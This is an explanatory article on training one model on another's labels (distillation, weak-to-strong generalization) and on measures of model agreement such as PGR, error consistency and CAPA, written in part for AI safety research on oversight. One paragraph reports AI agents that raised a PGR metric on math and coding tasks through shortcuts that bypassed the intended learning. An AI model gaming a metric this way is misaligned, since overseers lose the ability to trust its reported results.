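# When training on another model's labels transfers capability, and how model complementarity is measured

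## What does it mean to train one model on another model's labels, and what counts as a gain?

Developers can train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher or supervisor, instead of on answers that people have written or checked. Companies use this method to transfer the abilities of a large, expensive model to a smaller one. AI safety researchers also use small models to teach large ones, with the small model standing in for people who must supervise systems more capable than themselves.

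Training one model (the student) on labels from another (the teacher) can give the student a new ability, bring out one it already had, or make the student worse. What the teacher can add depends partly on where the two models differ. Two models are complementary when each correctly answers some questions that the other gets wrong. Researchers have recently studied whether complementarity measured before training can predict how much the student will gain.

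### Labels and losses

A hard label is a single answer from the teacher, such as "3" for a picture of a handwritten digit. A soft label is the teacher's full probability distribution over the possible answers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique distillation and argued that the probabilities of wrong answers hold much of what a good model has learned. For a photograph of a BMW, an image classifier may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot", and the ratio carries information about which things look alike.

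In one experiment, researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The teacher's soft labels for the other digits still showed how much each image resembled a 3. The student's built-in bias against answering "3" was much too strong, but after the researchers corrected it using a value tuned on the test set, the student recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in that set.

Very confident teachers weaken this effect because probabilities close to zero hardly influence training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide both models' raw scores by a number above 1, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This flattens the distributions, so small differences have more influence on training. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

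Training adjusts the student so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the target. For a hard label the usual loss is cross-entropy:

$$\ell(x,y) = -\log p_S(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_S(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives to label $y$ for input $x$. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the student gives the label a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) treats this loss as the length of the message needed to transmit the label to someone who has the student's predictions. Less probable labels need longer messages. The formula doesn't depend on whether the label is true, so training pushes the student towards the teacher's mistakes in the same way as towards its correct answers.

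For a soft label the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's distribution $p_T$ to the student's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_y p_T(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the teacher assigns three answers the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student assigns them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The divergence is about 0.10. It would be zero only if the two distributions were identical.

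The two losses are closely related. Li and Liu (2026) note in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that fitting a model to example answers by cross-entropy amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of those answers, up to a constant the model cannot change. If a teacher draws its hard labels at random from its own distribution, hard and soft labels therefore train the student towards the same distribution, and soft labels do so with less noise. If the teacher always outputs its top answer, the hard labels omit the probabilities it assigned to the other answers.

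Many training runs combine the teacher's labels with true ones. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, give the KL term a weight $\alpha$ and the cross-entropy on the true label a weight $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0$ means ordinary training without a teacher. Their students are language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the true label is the next token in the text. For language models, the source of the training text also matters. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes standard distillation, in which the student trains on text from the teacher, from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

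### Which model teaches which

The student is typically the smaller model, as *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work. It usually improves without matching its teacher, as in Hinton and colleagues' digit experiments. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the researchers also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74 errors.

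*Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a similar outcome. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on DeepSeek-R1's outputs brought the largest student close to R1 but not past it. The report concludes that distillation inherently limits the student to the teacher's level. This is not true in general, since students in other experiments have surpassed their teachers.

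The teacher and student can also be equally capable. Lu and Liu paired two 1.7-billion-parameter models that were each trained on 50 billion tokens and differed only in their random seed. The distilled student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks was 1.5 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of the same student trained without a teacher. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved by 1.0 percent on text like its training data and by 3.5 percent on other text.

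In weak-to-strong training the teacher is the less capable model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the standard experiment at OpenAI. They fine-tune a small model on true labels and use it to label new examples. They then fine-tune one copy of a large model on those labels and, for comparison, another copy on true labels. The large student usually outperforms its small teacher.

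A "weak" teacher may be smaller than its student but score higher on the task, because size, amount of training and score do not always go together. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), the teachers had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion. But the teachers had already been trained on the task's true labels, and on average they scored 4.1 points higher than the students did at the start.

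A model can also be trained on its own labels. If it trained on its own exact soft labels, the KL divergence would start at zero and it would learn nothing, so the labels must differ from its ordinary output. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) created this difference by changing how the model sampled its answers. They had it write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, at an altered temperature and with improbable tokens cut off, then fine-tuned it on the solutions without checking whether any worked. One model's score on a coding benchmark rose from 42.4 to 55.3 percent. Adjusting the original model's temperature without training never raised its score above 43.5 percent.

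In *GATES* (2026), the teacher and student are copies of the same model, but only the teacher sees a relevant document. The student learns from the teacher's answers to questions about that document. The student's accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose from 46 to 62 percent. According to the paper, a model that trains on its own labels without such an asymmetry can reinforce its systematic errors.

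### What can raise the student's score

Burns and colleagues explained that a weak teacher might suffice because a strong model has already learned much of what the task requires, and the labels only need to elicit it. Li and Liu make this idea more exact by defining a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling and training. Training elicits a capability when it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creates one when it adds behaviours to the set. The definition needs the practical limit because a language model gives almost any string of text some probability above zero, so without the limit almost any behaviour would already be in the set.

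*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy as the chance that a model solves a problem in one attempt, and capability as the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, the second chance is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts therefore has very low accuracy on it, but a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises accuracy on such a problem may have elicited an ability the model already had.

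A teacher can also supply knowledge the student lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a mathematics model with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version solved more problems however many attempts each model had, which suggests it had acquired something new. To find the cause, Kim and colleagues trained a student only on a teacher's answers to questions the student could already sometimes solve, and compared it with a model that DeepSeek had distilled from a reported 800,000 responses. Both gained accuracy, but only DeepSeek's model gained much capability, and they concluded that capability grows only when the labels contain new knowledge. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two training sets came from different groups and also differed in other ways.

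The third source of improvement is the true labels that the teacher learned from in the weak-to-strong experiments, because its outputs pass on part of what those labels contained. To separate this effect, *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a baseline in which the same student trains directly on the teacher's small set of true labels. The outperforming ratio is this baseline's error divided by the error of the teacher-trained student. A ratio below 1 means the student does better when trained on those true labels than on the teacher's outputs. In one of the paper's simulations, the student beat its teacher but still did worse than the baseline.

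We can't tell from a higher score alone which of these causes produced it. Donoway and colleagues note that a model with a hidden ability and a model without the ability can score the same before training, and that accuracy can rise with more data in both cases. For each training example, they propose measuring how much worse the model predicted the label before training on that example than the finished model predicts new labels. The sum of these differences estimates how much usable information the model gained from the training labels. A simpler check is to prompt the student well before training it. Burns and colleagues found that for their largest models, a prompt with five solved examples rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks, so a gain over a poorly prompted student may come only from eliciting an ability it already had.

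### Measuring the gain

The gain is the student's accuracy after training minus its accuracy before. The margin over the teacher is the trained student's accuracy minus the teacher's. Burns and colleagues introduced another yardstick, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as follows, here with the terms renamed:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

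A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on true labels.

Suppose a student scores 60 percent before training and its teacher scores 70. The student reaches 75 after training on the teacher's labels, and the same student reaches 80 when trained on true labels instead. The gain is 15 points, the margin over the teacher is 5, and PGR is 5/10, or 0.5. If the student had reached only 68 with the teacher's labels, it would have gained 8 points but still scored below its teacher, with a PGR of −0.2.

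| Case | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Student on true labels | Gain | Margin over teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 | +15 | +5 | 0.5 |
| Student stays below teacher | 60 | 70 | 68 | 80 | +8 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Goel and colleagues, averages | 75.1 | 79.2 | 82.5 | 86.3 | +7.4 | +3.3 | 0.46 |
| Kim and colleagues | 62.6 | 74.8 | 74.2 | – | +11.6 | −0.6 | – |

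The PGR for Goel and colleagues is calculated from their average scores, so it may differ from the average PGR of their 180 training runs. In the row for Kim and colleagues, the teacher is a copy of the student trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. Training on the teacher's solutions brought the student almost to the teacher's level. When the student trained on its own correct solutions instead, it gained only 0.8 points.

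PGR does not account for the student's starting point. If the student in the worked example had begun at 74, it would have gained only one point, but its PGR would still be 0.5. PGR also becomes unstable when the teacher is nearly as good as the student trained on true labels. If the teacher scores 79 and that student scores 80, a half-point change in the score of the student trained on the teacher's labels changes PGR by 0.5. PGR makes little sense for a strong teacher with a weak student. Hinton and colleagues' small network removed 72 of the 79 errors that separated it from its teacher, but its PGR was 0.09.

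A high PGR also doesn't prove that the student learned from the teacher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to raise PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two researchers who had spent a week tuning earlier methods. On mathematics and coding tasks, however, the agents found ways to score well without using the teacher's labels or the student's hidden abilities. For example, they exploited the fact that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem is often correct.

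### Right and wrong answers, item by item

Overall scores don't show which questions each model gets right, but a two-by-two table does. The table below uses the 100 questions from the worked example and the student's results before training. The teacher's score of 70 and the student's score of 60 would fit other tables too, because the number of questions that only the teacher gets right could be anywhere from 10 to 40.

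| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher right** | Both right: 45 | Teacher only: 25 |
| **Teacher wrong** | Student only: 15 | Both wrong: 15 |

The 25 questions that only the teacher answers correctly are positive flips, the usual proxy for complementary knowledge. The 15 that both models get wrong are shared errors. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would gain all 25 positive flips, lose the 15 questions that only it had right, and score 70. To reach 75, it has to be right on some questions where the teacher is wrong. For example, it could keep the 45 that both had right, gain 20 of the positive flips, keep 8 of its own 15, and solve 2 of the shared errors. Statistics of agreement between models use the same four cells to estimate how much of the overlap chance would produce.

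Goel and colleagues drew a similar table but replaced the starting student with the student trained on true labels, as an estimate of what elicitation alone could achieve. The teacher-trained student correctly answered 71.9 percent of the test questions that the true-label student got right and the teacher got wrong, which they credit to elicitation, and 42.2 percent of those that only the teacher got right, which they credit to knowledge from the teacher. A student that took full advantage of both sources would gain 14.1 points, compared with 11.2 from training on true labels, so the supposed ceiling in PGR is not a true upper limit.

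The 42.2 percent figure is the less reliable of the two. The tasks, from Burns and colleagues' collection, have only two possible answers per question, so a student can get the right answer by luck. A second student trained on true labels with a different random seed would also correct some of the first student's mistakes without help from the teacher.

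## How is agreement between two models measured?

Agreement between two models can mean that they give the same answers, or only that they are right and wrong on the same questions. Suppose a teacher and a student answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, before the student has had any training from the teacher:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher right** | 62 | 18 |
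| **Teacher wrong** | 8 | 12 (9 with the same wrong answer) |

The teacher scores 80 percent and the student 70. The measures below are all functional, meaning they compare the models' outputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) contrasts them with representational measures, which compare the activations inside two networks. Functional measures work even when a model's developers keep its weights private.

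### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer. Here it is (62 + 9)/100, or 71 percent. If only right and wrong matter, the three questions with different wrong answers also count as agreement, and the figure is 74 percent. Raw agreement is a useful quick check, and the version that compares answers directly doesn't require the true answers. But accurate models agree often whatever else they have in common. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, compared with 50 percent if each is right half the time.

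The usual correction for chance has this form:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models. A value of 0 means chance-level agreement, 1 means complete agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Several measures share this formula but define its two terms differently.

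Cohen's kappa comes from psychology, medicine and the social sciences, where researchers use it to compare two people who sort the same items into categories. It calculates chance agreement from the class marginals, the overall shares of items that each rater puts in each category $k$:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \sum_k P_T(k)\,P_S(k)$$

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from class marginals, the rates at which each model chooses each category. This works when a category means the same thing for every item, as a diagnosis does. In a multiple-choice test, "A" stands for a different answer in each question. Suppose two models agree on 71 percent of questions and each chooses every letter a quarter of the time. Chance agreement is then 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and kappa is (0.71 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.61. Now suppose the options are reordered so that the correct one is always A and the wrong ones are in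 random order, and the models choose the same options as before. The teacher now answers "A" 80 percent of the time and the student 70 percent, so expected chance agreement rises to 0.58 and kappa falls to 0.31. Goel and colleagues reject class marginals because they change when the options are reordered.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, avoided the problem by recording only whether each answer was right. Their measure, error consistency, takes the 74 percent as observed agreement and calculates chance from the accuracies $a_T$ and $a_S$:

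$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_T a_S + (1-a_T)(1-a_S)$$

In the example, the agreement expected by chance is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, so error consistency is (0.74 − 0.62)/0.38 = 0.32. Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. On three sets of altered images, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. Consistency between networks and people was close to chance on two of the sets. Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar strategy.

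*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets error consistency by supposing that one model copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of questions and answers the rest independently. If the two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals that share. If their accuracies differ, the share depends on which model copies. In the example, the student would have to copy the teacher on 37.5 percent of questions, but the teacher would have to copy the student on only 29 percent to produce the same error consistency.

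Unequal accuracies also limit how high error consistency can be. If a teacher is 80 percent accurate and a student is 70 percent accurate, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 10 percent of questions, so their error consistency can't exceed 0.74. If one model is perfect and the other isn't, error consistency is zero, however accurate the other is. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low consistency between people and networks to such gaps in accuracy.

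Another way to describe shared mistakes is the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to split the rate of joint errors into two parts. With error rates $e_T$ and $e_S$:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_T e_S + \rho\sqrt{e_T(1-e_T)\,e_S(1-e_S)}$$

In the example, the models share 12 errors, whereas independent errors would overlap on 6, which makes $\rho$ about 0.33. The highest correlation possible at these error rates is 0.76. Error correlation and error consistency are both based on how far shared errors exceed chance, here by 6 questions in 100, and differ only in how they scale that excess.

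The split is useful because a lower correlation may barely reduce the number of shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same statements, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its internal activations. With one kind of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent.

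Neither error consistency nor error correlation depends on which wrong answers the models gave. In the example, both values would be unchanged if the two models had given different wrong answers from each other for each of the 12 shared errors.

### Comparing probabilities

The KL divergence, already familiar as a training loss, also measures how far apart two models' probabilities are. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetric version that compares each distribution with their average, $m = (p_T + p_S)/2$:

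$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, m)$$

With natural logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) lies between 0 and 0.69, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. Suppose each model in the worked example gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. Both divergences are zero on the 71 questions where the answers match. On the other 29, the KL divergence is 1.17 and the JSD is 0.25. Averaged over the whole test, the KL divergence is 0.34 and the JSD is 0.07.

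Divergences capture differences in confidence that hard labels omit. A model that gives two options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 chooses the same answer as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49, but is much more confident. However, neither divergence depends on which answer is correct. If the student's answers had been the correct ones on the 18 questions that only the teacher got right, both averages would be the same. Two accurate models also tend to have a low divergence because both put most of their probability on the correct option. Goel and colleagues describe correcting the JSD for this as an open problem.

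### How CAPA is built

Goel and colleagues wanted a measure that corrects for accuracy, counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the models' output probabilities. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the kappa formula but redefines its two terms, observed agreement and agreement expected by chance.

For the observed term, imagine drawing one answer at random from each model's distribution on a question. The chance that both draws give option $o$ is the product of the two probabilities. Adding these products over all options gives the chance of a match, and averaging over the set of questions $D$ gives observed agreement:

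$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_T(o \mid x)\,p_S(o \mid x)$$

With hard labels, each model gives its answer a probability of 1. The inner sum is then 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't, so the average is the raw agreement of 0.71.

The chance term describes two imaginary models that are as good as the real ones on average but answer independently. Let $\bar p_T$ and $\bar p_S$ be the average probabilities that the real models give to the correct option. The imaginary models give the correct option these probabilities on every question, so they agree on the right answer with probability $\bar p_T \bar p_S$. With hard labels, these averages are the accuracies, and the product is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

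Each imaginary model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. If a question has $m$ options, each of the $m-1$ wrong ones gets $(1-\bar p_T)/(m-1)$ from the teacher and $(1-\bar p_S)/(m-1)$ from the student. Multiplying these and adding over the wrong options leaves a single factor of $m-1$ in the denominator. When questions have different numbers of options $m_x$, CAPA averages that factor:

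$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_T\,\bar p_S + (1-\bar p_T)(1-\bar p_S)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{m_x-1}$$

In the example, the second part is 0.2 × 0.3/3 = 0.02, so chance agreement is 0.58 and CAPA is (0.71 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.31. Cohen's kappa had the same value when the questions were reprinted with every correct answer at A. CAPA has the same effect as that reprinting, because "correct" is the only category that means the same thing on every question.

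CAPA improves on error consistency by taking into account whether the models give the same wrong answer. If the models had given different wrong answers on all 12 questions they both missed, CAPA would fall to 0.10, while error consistency would stay at 0.32. If they had given the same wrong answer on all 12, CAPA would be 0.38. On two-option questions there is only one wrong answer, so with hard labels the two measures are identical.

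### Swapping the teacher and the student

If the 70 percent model teaches the 80 percent model instead, the 18 questions that only the 80 percent model got right now count as questions that only the student got right.

| Measure | Original roles | Roles swapped | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 71% | 71% | Rises with accuracy |
| Cohen's kappa (letters used equally) | 0.61 | 0.61 | Depends on the order of the options |
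| Error consistency | 0.32 | 0.32 | Different wrong answers count as agreement |
| Error correlation | 0.33 | 0.33 | Different wrong answers count as agreement |
| CAPA (hard labels) | 0.31 | 0.31 | Chance term assumes evenly spread wrong answers |
| Positive flips | 18% | 8% | No correction for accuracy or lucky guesses |

Positive flips are the only measure in the table that changes when the two models swap roles. A symmetric measure gives the same number either way, so it can't show which model should be the teacher. KL divergence can also change with the swap, but the change doesn't show which model is right. For the earlier example distributions, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), it rises from 0.10 to 0.12 whichever option is correct.

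Positive flips and error consistency are still closely related. The share of positive flips is what independence would give, minus the excess of shared errors over chance:

$$\text{positive flips} = a_T(1-a_S) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,(1-c_{\text{exp}})$$

Here $\kappa$ is error consistency, and the result is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. For fixed accuracies, lower error consistency therefore means more positive flips. The share of questions that only the student gets right rises by the same amount, since the difference between the two shares always equals the gap in accuracy. The relationship is weaker across teachers with different accuracies. A 60 percent teacher with the same error consistency of 0.32 would give this student positive flips on only 11 percent of questions.

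A related figure, sometimes called "%Flips", adds both directions together and would be 26 percent here. It is also symmetric, so it can't replace the count of positive flips. But that count includes lucky guesses. A teacher that guessed at random would be right on 7 or 8 of the student's 30 errors.

### Do CAPA's assumptions hold?

On some questions, many models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. They would have matched 33 percent of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random, with equal probability. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

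Models also tend to choose the same wrong option on exams in specialist subjects. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of finance questions, the most common wrong option received a median of 92 percent of the wrong answers on a set of hard questions. If each wrong option had been equally likely to be chosen, the figure would have been about 61 percent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

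Tempting wrong options raise CAPA even for two models with nothing else in common. Suppose two models each answer 40 percent of four-option questions correctly, independently of each other, and choose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time when both are wrong. Their CAPA is 0.13 instead of zero. For independent models with accuracies of 80 and 70 percent, the same match rate gives a CAPA of only 0.04, because they are rarely both wrong. The assumption that models choose evenly among wrong options therefore matters most on hard tests.

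Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, replaced the assumption that wrong answers are evenly spread with an estimate. For each pair among 38 models, they calculated how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question matched. Wrong answers from different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread would predict. Their measure also leaves out questions that both models answer correctly. With both measures corrected for chance, their measure and CAPA ranked pairs of models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 1.00 on eight benchmarks, but CAPA's values were higher. CAPA's ranking of pairs is therefore more reliable than the distance of any one value from zero.

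**Equally hard questions.** CAPA and error consistency both compare the two models with hypothetical models, each of which has the same chance of being right on every question. In the worked example, suppose 50 of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right. On the other 50, the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student 40 percent, independently of each other. The expected result is 62 both right, 18 teacher only, 8 student only and 12 both wrong, which matches the table. The error consistency of 0.32 could therefore come entirely from mixing easy and hard questions, since it would be zero on the hard half alone.

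Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this on real data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. On two large collections of test results, one with 72 models and 14,042 questions, allowing for difficulty removed much of the apparent excess agreement and in some cases made it slightly negative. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that had to reason about their teammates. In that study, differences in difficulty alone predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as assuming independence did.

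But researchers estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own results. If every model in the sample has the same gap in its knowledge, the questions in that gap look hard and the shared weakness disappears from the statistics. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, these did not appear correlated, but the correlation emerged as the researchers added models from other developers. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise choosing the chance model on theoretical grounds and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

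For someone choosing a teacher, this dispute matters more for explaining shared errors than for counting them. The teacher gives no correct labels on the 12 questions that both models get wrong, whether the cause is difficulty or similar training.

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70 percent are right. For calibrated models, the average probability of the correct option is close to accuracy, which is the justification for using that average in CAPA. But CAPA's dependence on confidence goes further. In the version of the example where both models give their chosen answer 0.7 and each other option 0.1, observed agreement is 0.416 and chance agreement is 0.369. CAPA is therefore 0.07, down from 0.31 with hard labels, even though the models' top answers are the same.

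A less confident model scores low even against itself. If the student kept these probabilities, its CAPA with an exact copy of itself would be 0.26, while the divergence between the two would be zero. CAPA compares separate random draws, and two draws from the same uncertain distribution often differ. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA approaches 1 only when the models are nearly certain of their answers, and they regard this sensitivity to confidence as an advantage. It also means that changing a model's temperature can change its CAPA. Reporting the hard-label value as well shows how much of the difference in CAPA between two pairs of models comes from confidence.

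Accuracy also complicates comparisons. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that on two-option tasks, the same CAPA value can correspond to very different underlying error correlations, depending on how often the models choose each answer.

### Answers without options

CAPA's chance term depends on the number of wrong options, which a question with a numerical or written answer doesn't specify. For short answers that a program can match exactly, Goel and colleagues suggest assuming that independent models never give the same wrong answer. Chance agreement is then the product of the models' accuracies. If the worked example had consisted of such questions, CAPA would be (0.71 − 0.56)/0.44 = 0.34. The assumption is doubtful where a common mistake leads many models to the same wrong number. Tieman and Markou's estimate from other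 models covers these cases, because it requires only a rule for deciding when two answers match.

For longer text, researchers usually measure similarity without checking whether the text is correct. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) uses two such measures. One turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The other divides the number of four-character sequences that two responses share by the number that appear in either. By the second measure, "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe" have a similarity of 0.56, although they contradict each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses 25 metrics to measure similarity of meaning separately from similarity of vocabulary, grammar, structure and style.

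Tieman and Markou tried to link free text to shared mistakes. They compressed pairs of responses to the same prompts, together and separately. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of response $x$, and $xy$ is the two responses joined together, the distance between them is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

Two responses with many patterns in common compress well together, so the distance between them is small. The researchers removed the part of the distance that the same text with its bytes shuffled would predict. Before this correction, model pairs with a larger distance shared slightly more wrong answers. Pairs with a larger corrected distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. With the compression measure held fixed, differences in meaning did not predict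 fewer shared wrong answers.

That link is modest and holds for models on average, so it can't identify the questions on which a teacher would help. Goel and colleagues leave a measure for free text to future work, and Jo and colleagues say it remains unclear what a suitable chance model would be. Error consistency and positive flips can still be computed where a person or program can mark each response right or wrong.

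Without true answers, neither can be calculated, but shared errors can sometimes still be detected. Gorbett and colleagues give both models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so the share of pairs on which both models do this is a minimum for their shared errors. However, the method detects no shared errors if both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

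### How many questions are enough?

All these figures are estimates from a sample of questions. Klein and colleagues calculate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. The bootstrap draws $N$ questions at random from a test of $N$ questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates error consistency. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. Each draw must keep the two models' results on a question together. The same procedure should in principle work for CAPA.

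The intervals are wide, still spanning about 0.2 with 400 questions in simulations where the true error consistency was 0.5. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 questions, with accuracies near 75 percent and no higher than 90, because very accurate models make too few errors to compare. On small samples, the estimates for such models also tend to be too low. When the researchers recalculated a well-known comparison of 52 image-recognition networks with people, people were still more consistent with each other than with networks, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

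For the worked example, a standard large-sample approximation gives the following intervals, assuming the proportions in the table stay the same:

| Questions | Error consistency, 95% interval | Positive flips, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.52 | 10 to 26% |
| 400 | 0.21 to 0.42 | 14 to 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 to 0.38 | 16 to 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.30 to 0.34 | 17 to 19% |

A hundred questions can show little more than that these two models share more errors than chance would produce. A thousand are enough to distinguish an error consistency of 0.3 from 0.5. Choosing between two teachers whose error consistencies differ by only a few hundredths would take closer to ten thousand.

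### Before and after training

The same formulas can measure agreement between a teacher and student before or after training. Agreement before training might help predict the gain, since it can be measured on the two existing models. Training then pushes the student towards the teacher's labels, so agreement measured afterwards is partly a result of the training.

Suppose the student in the example learns to copy its teacher perfectly. Its error consistency with the teacher rises from 0.32 to 1, and its score rises from 70 to 80. If the stronger model instead learns to copy the weaker one perfectly, error consistency rises by the same amount, but the student's score falls from 80 to 70. High agreement after training therefore shows that the student has copied its teacher, but not whether its score has improved.

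Goel and colleagues measured CAPA between the teacher and the untrained student to test whether it predicts gains. Theoretical work on weak-to-strong training more often uses misfit, the disagreement that remains after training. A relationship between misfit and the final score can help explain a result, but nobody can use it to choose a teacher before training.

A fair test of a predictor also needs separate questions for measuring agreement and gain. If a student does badly on a set of questions by chance before training, that set will contain many positive flips, and the student's score on it is likely to recover somewhat even if the teacher adds nothing. Using the same questions for both measurements would therefore make positive flips look like a better predictor than they are. Goel and colleagues avoided this by measuring agreement on a validation set and gain on a separate test set.

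## Does disagreement mean that the other model knows something the student does not?

In the worked example, the teacher correctly answers 18 questions that the student gets wrong. Some of these may require knowledge the student lacks, while others may be questions the student would have got right after a slightly different training run. Both kinds count as positive flips.

Long before large language models existed, work on co-training showed that learners that differ can teach each other, and work on ensembles found that how much learners differ is a poor guide to the benefit of combining them.

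### Co-training

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) had two classifiers label examples for each other. The classifiers had to recognise course home pages among 1,051 web pages from university computer science departments. One used only the words on a page, and the other used only the words in links pointing to it. Both started with 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier picked the unlabelled page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not, and added all four with those labels to a shared training set.

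The page classifier's error rate was 6.2 percent after co-training, compared with 12.9 percent after training on the 12 labelled pages alone. The link classifier's error rate fell only from 12.4 to 11.6 percent, perhaps because links contain few words. These are averages over five random splits of one dataset, on which always answering "no" would give an error rate of 22 percent.

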